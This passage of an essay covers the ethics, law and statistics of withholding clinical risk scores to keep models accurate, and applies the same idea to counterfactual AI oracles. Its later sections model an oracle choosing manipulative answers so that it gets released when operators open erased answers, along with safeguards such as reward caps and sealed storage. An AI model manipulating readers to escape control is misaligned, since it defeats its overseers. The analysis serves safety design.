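Withholding scores only from volunteers preserves the most autonomy, but it biases the outcomes the model learns from. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same values for every variable the model uses. A hundred of them volunteer, and their risk is 12% because they take good care of themselves. The other 900 have a risk of 20%. The right score for the whole group is 19.2%, but a model trained on the volunteers outputs 12%. Recruiting more volunteers like these would not correct the error. Developers can balance the volunteers by age and sex, but Chislett and colleagues point out that this does not correct for unrecorded differences.

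The error could also be dangerous, because an underestimate steers treatment away from people who need it. Trying to recruit a more representative group may also put pressure on members of a minority to give up the current score, if they hear that the next one will work badly for them unless more of them volunteer.

PRERISK obtained consent before randomizing, so both arms contain only women who agreed to take part, and the comparison between them is fair. The concealed arm may still not be typical of patients in general, because the trial excluded women who could not give written consent and had no data on those who declined.

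Letting people opt out causes less bias if few do so. Suppose the hospital draws at random from the same 1,000 patients, and 30 refuse. If those 30 have a risk of 30% and the others have a risk of 19%, the model learns 19% when the true average is 19.3%. Snooks and colleagues used a limited version of this approach. They did not ask patients individually for consent to analyze anonymized records, but posters in each practice explained how to withdraw, which protected only the patients who noticed them. Patients could not opt out of the random order in which practices received the score.

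### What the rules allow

In the UK, according to Chislett and colleagues, hospitals do not necessarily need consent to train a model on patients' records, and they don't need it to use a model in care. Neither rule covers whether a hospital may withhold a score that it could have shown. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may require consent on ethical grounds, even though asking for it would bias the sample.

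The US Common Rule, which covers federally funded research, lets a review board waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted similar criteria in December 2023 for the studies it regulates. A hospital has a good argument that a holdout set is impracticable with individual consent, because using only volunteers would bias it. The minimal-risk requirement is harder to meet: withholding a score that predicts admissions over the next year might qualify, but withholding an alert shown to save lives within hours would not.

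Rules on updating medical AI also affect how useful a holdout set is. In their 2023 draft, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote that the European Union treated every update as a new score needing approval, while the US was moving toward letting developers update without seeking approval each time. They worried that biases from naive updating could then go unnoticed. Under December 2024 guidance, the FDA lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, along with a protocol for collecting data and retraining. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also provides for changes that a developer specifies beforehand. A developer could include a holdout set in such a plan. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend deciding how to update a score before anyone uses it.

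Patients may not accept the practice even if it is legal. Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system, and they call for much more research, with patients and clinicians involved in any plan.

### SPARRA and the Epic Sepsis Model

Chislett and colleagues apply their principles to two real models and reach opposite conclusions. They think withholding SPARRA scores may be defensible, because the emergency admission being predicted may be months away, the score is a small part of what a family doctor considers, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be slight. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they say a holdout set, even with consent, would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics." Those patients are already in hospital and in immediate danger, and many are too ill to give meaningful consent.

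The Welsh trial supports the first conclusion, since patients were no worse off before their practices had PRISM, a very similar score. But the features that limit the harm of withholding SPARRA scores also make withholding them less necessary. If doctors rarely act on a score, it hardly changes outcomes, and naive updating does little damage. Staff logged in to PRISM an average of only eight times per practice during the trial, although most practices printed lists of patients from it.

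SPARRA may not drift much either. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the developers trained a model on data up to May 2014, used it unchanged until 2017, and found no significant loss of accuracy. Doctors could see SPARRA's version 3 scores throughout, so the test shows that risk was stable while a score was in use. It is weaker evidence that risk would be stable without one.

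The stronger reason to update SPARRA was that newer methods worked better. The 50,000 people whom version 4 ranked as highest-risk included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission than version 3's top 50,000 did. A health service in this position may need a holdout set only once, in the period before it replaces a model, rather than every year.

The conclusion about sepsis is harder to assess. MetroHealth had already randomized the same model's alerts, but it did so before anyone knew whether they helped, and it stopped when they seemed to help. That is consistent with the view of Chislett and colleagues, who assume that the model helps. This assumption may be false at the county hospitals where the median alert came too late to serve as a warning.

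If the alerts reduce deaths as much as the MetroHealth figures suggest, hiding them for 1,000 such patients would lead to about 39 more deaths, though the data are compatible with anything from 4 fewer to 82 more. Suppose an outdated model loses a tenth of the alerts' benefit, or 3.9 lives per 1,000 patients. A holdout set of 1,000 that fully restored the model's accuracy would then prevent more deaths than it caused once the new version had served about 10,000 patients, a number that a large hospital chain could reach.

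So a sepsis holdout could save lives overall. This would still be true if the condition were deadlier, because making every harm in the example ten times as great would leave the break-even point at 10,000 patients. The objection has to be that a hospital should not expose very sick patients to a serious risk for the sake of others when the patients haven't agreed to it and are in no state to agree.

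### Is it worse to refuse a holdout set?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be the less ethical choice, because a holdout set deprives only a limited number of patients of the score's help, while the score becomes less accurate for everybody without one. Nobody asks patients to consent to an outdated score either, or to one biased by naive updating. Chislett and colleagues accept much of this and say that every option violates some ethical principle, so a violation alone cannot rule out a holdout set.

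The argument depends on facts that a board can check. The score must improve care, the risks must drift enough for accuracy to matter, and there must be no other way to keep the score accurate with less harm to patients. If any of these conditions fails, the hospital takes something from patients for little benefit. The argument also relies on total harm across patients, so it doesn't limit how much one patient can lose unless someone adds a limit.

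Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow for such a limit. If leaving even one patient unscored is unacceptable, the cost per unscored patient in their formula becomes infinite, and the hospital must accept a less accurate score. At the other extreme, they give tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as cases where doctors often manage well without a score. Their argument is convincing for conditions like these, but for sepsis it mainly shows what the hospital gives up by protecting its current patients. They also cite a sepsis score that increasingly overestimated risk during the Covid-19 pandemic, so drift is a real problem there.

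A hospital that rules out a full holdout set has partial substitutes. It can learn from hospitals that have not yet installed the alert, if their patients and care are similar. It can also withhold alerts only from patients just above the alert threshold, who are likely to be less ill than those with the highest scores. But these patients may still benefit from alerts. In a study by Gallo and colleagues, summarized in the review of causal methods mentioned above, an alert followed by a meeting of nurse and physician reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points among patients near the threshold.

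### What a hospital has to build

Withholding risk scores takes work even when every patient agrees to it. MetroHealth's trial ran for four months, but the hospital spent about two years on the project. A committee of specialists in quality, infectious disease, pharmacy, emergency medicine and informatics agreed on the plan, and the software ran silently for nine months so the committee could check it. During the trial, the team reviewed the data every two weeks.

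Some hidden scores cost nearly as much as visible ones. In PRERISK, even the concealed arm needed blood tests, which their manufacturer paid for. A score that uses only existing records, like SPARRA, requires no extra tests or blood draws.

The software also has to record what it hid, when, from whom, and which version of the model was in use. MetroHealth simplified the assignment by using the last digit of each patient's internal ID number. This kept returning patients in the same arm without a separate list. But anyone who knows the rule can predict the assignment, so using such a rule with an oracle would be a serious mistake.

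Staff will sometimes override the plan. PRERISK's doctors did so in both directions, and the researchers thought the doctors were probably right to send home women whose scores called for admission. A hospital with a concealed arm should let a worried clinician reveal a hidden score, as long as the software logs it and analysts keep the patient in the original arm. If clinicians often reveal scores, the hospital should reconsider the scheme, because the people closest to the patients evidently do not think the score is safe to hide.

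The wait for outcomes depends on what the model predicts. MetroHealth had each patient's results 28 days after they arrived. SPARRA's developers would wait a year after the last person entered the holdout set, and patients would keep using the old score in the meantime.

### When an oracle's answer is urgent

An oracle's operators face a less familiar version of the board's problem. A withheld risk score usually affects one patient, who still has a doctor, whereas a withheld answer about an epidemic could affect millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the oracle. The oracle's users can agree in advance to go without some answers, but they can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

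Suppose people ask an oracle 10,000 questions a year, 10 of which are urgent. If ε is 3%, there is a 26% chance that at least one urgent answer goes unread each year. A hospital would exempt urgent cases and always show the score, but an oracle has no incentive to be accurate on questions it recognizes as exempt.

The operators are better off putting the question to human experts or an ordinary forecasting model, whose weaknesses they understand better, instead of the oracle. For an oracle, exempting a class of questions should therefore mean not asking it those questions. This doesn't reduce safety, but it prevents people from using the oracle for some of the questions where they would most want a very capable one.

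### The temptation to look

After an erasure, the answer to an urgent question is still in storage, where somebody could open it. A doctor who opens a hidden score makes one of the hospital's data points somewhat less accurate. But if an oracle can predict that its operators will open erased answers to urgent questions, it again has an incentive to choose answers for their effect on readers.

To see how large that reason is, suppose an accurate answer earns a reward of 1 in an unread episode, and a manipulative one earns nothing unless somebody opens it. If it is opened, it gets the oracle released, which brings a reward of M. With a probability q that someone looks, manipulation pays better when

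q × M > 1

If people open 1% of erased answers (q = 1%), manipulation has a higher expected reward than accuracy when M is above 100. The erasure probability ε cancels because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. Operators can reduce the danger by capping the reward close to what an accurate answer earns. With a cap of 2, manipulation would have the higher expected reward only if people opened more than half of the erased answers. The cap works only if an escaped oracle can't alter it.

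The more direct protection is to make the withheld answer hard to look at. Software can keep it sealed until the outcome is known, and the operators can require several people to approve any earlier access. They should set these rules before anyone asks an urgent question, because nobody will want to agree to them during an emergency.

### Questions without a ready-made outcome

Some questions have no answer that an automated system could check. For example, no database will record which of 20 research projects did the most good. The counterfactual oracle is of no use for such questions, because erasing an answer would deprive the operators of it without producing a meaningful reward.

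For such questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using a low-bandwidth oracle instead, which chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read its choice. The operators could fund the project it picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. People can judge that themselves, so the question does not need an automatic scorer.

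This design has its own risks. The oracle's choice can be self-fulfilling, for example if a stock rises because the oracle named it. Even if each answer on the list is safe by itself, answers to several questions may be unsafe when people combine them. The design avoids the harm of withholding answers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if people had not read the answer.

Other questions, such as whether a drug works, have an outcome only if somebody runs a test. Suppose the operators ask about 200 drugs, of which 10 work, and erase a tenth of the answers. They must then test about 20 drugs without seeing the oracle's predictions, and about 19 of those drugs will fail. If they could read every answer, and the answers were good, they would skip most of those tests. Patients in the tests may therefore receive drugs that the oracle had correctly predicted were useless or harmful.

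Testing only the drugs that experts already consider promising would leave the oracle with no outcomes for the rest. Asking only about drugs that researchers plan to test regardless of the oracle's answer would be better. Getting the outcome then requires no extra trial, and a review board has already judged the planned trial on its own merits. But people can't use the answers to decide which drugs to test, which may be why they wanted the oracle.

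### A checklist

"Exempt" in this table means always showing a risk score, or never putting the question to an oracle.

| Situation | What to do | What an exemption costs in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the prediction helps | Withhold at random, with a stopping rule set in advance | There is no fair test of the prediction or of its effect |
| It helps, but going without it is low-risk | Withhold as few as accuracy requires, tell people about the scheme and let them opt out | The model slowly goes out of date for everyone |
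| Going without it could cause serious harm, and those affected can't agree to the risk | Exempt | The model has to extrapolate to these cases, often the ones where errors matter most |
| Risks are stable and no new version is planned | Show every risk score, but keep an oracle's ε above its safety minimum | Little for a risk score, unless drift begins unnoticed |
| Nobody will record the outcome unless people see the prediction | Exempt, or arrange to measure the outcome anyway | None, because withholding would have produced no usable data |
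| Staff are likely to open hidden predictions | Fix the access rules first, and exempt if that fails | The same as for any other exempt case, but leaked data would also have been misleading |
| Only volunteers would go without | Use them to test whether the scheme works, and avoid relying on them alone for training | Exempting everyone else biases the model toward people like the volunteers |
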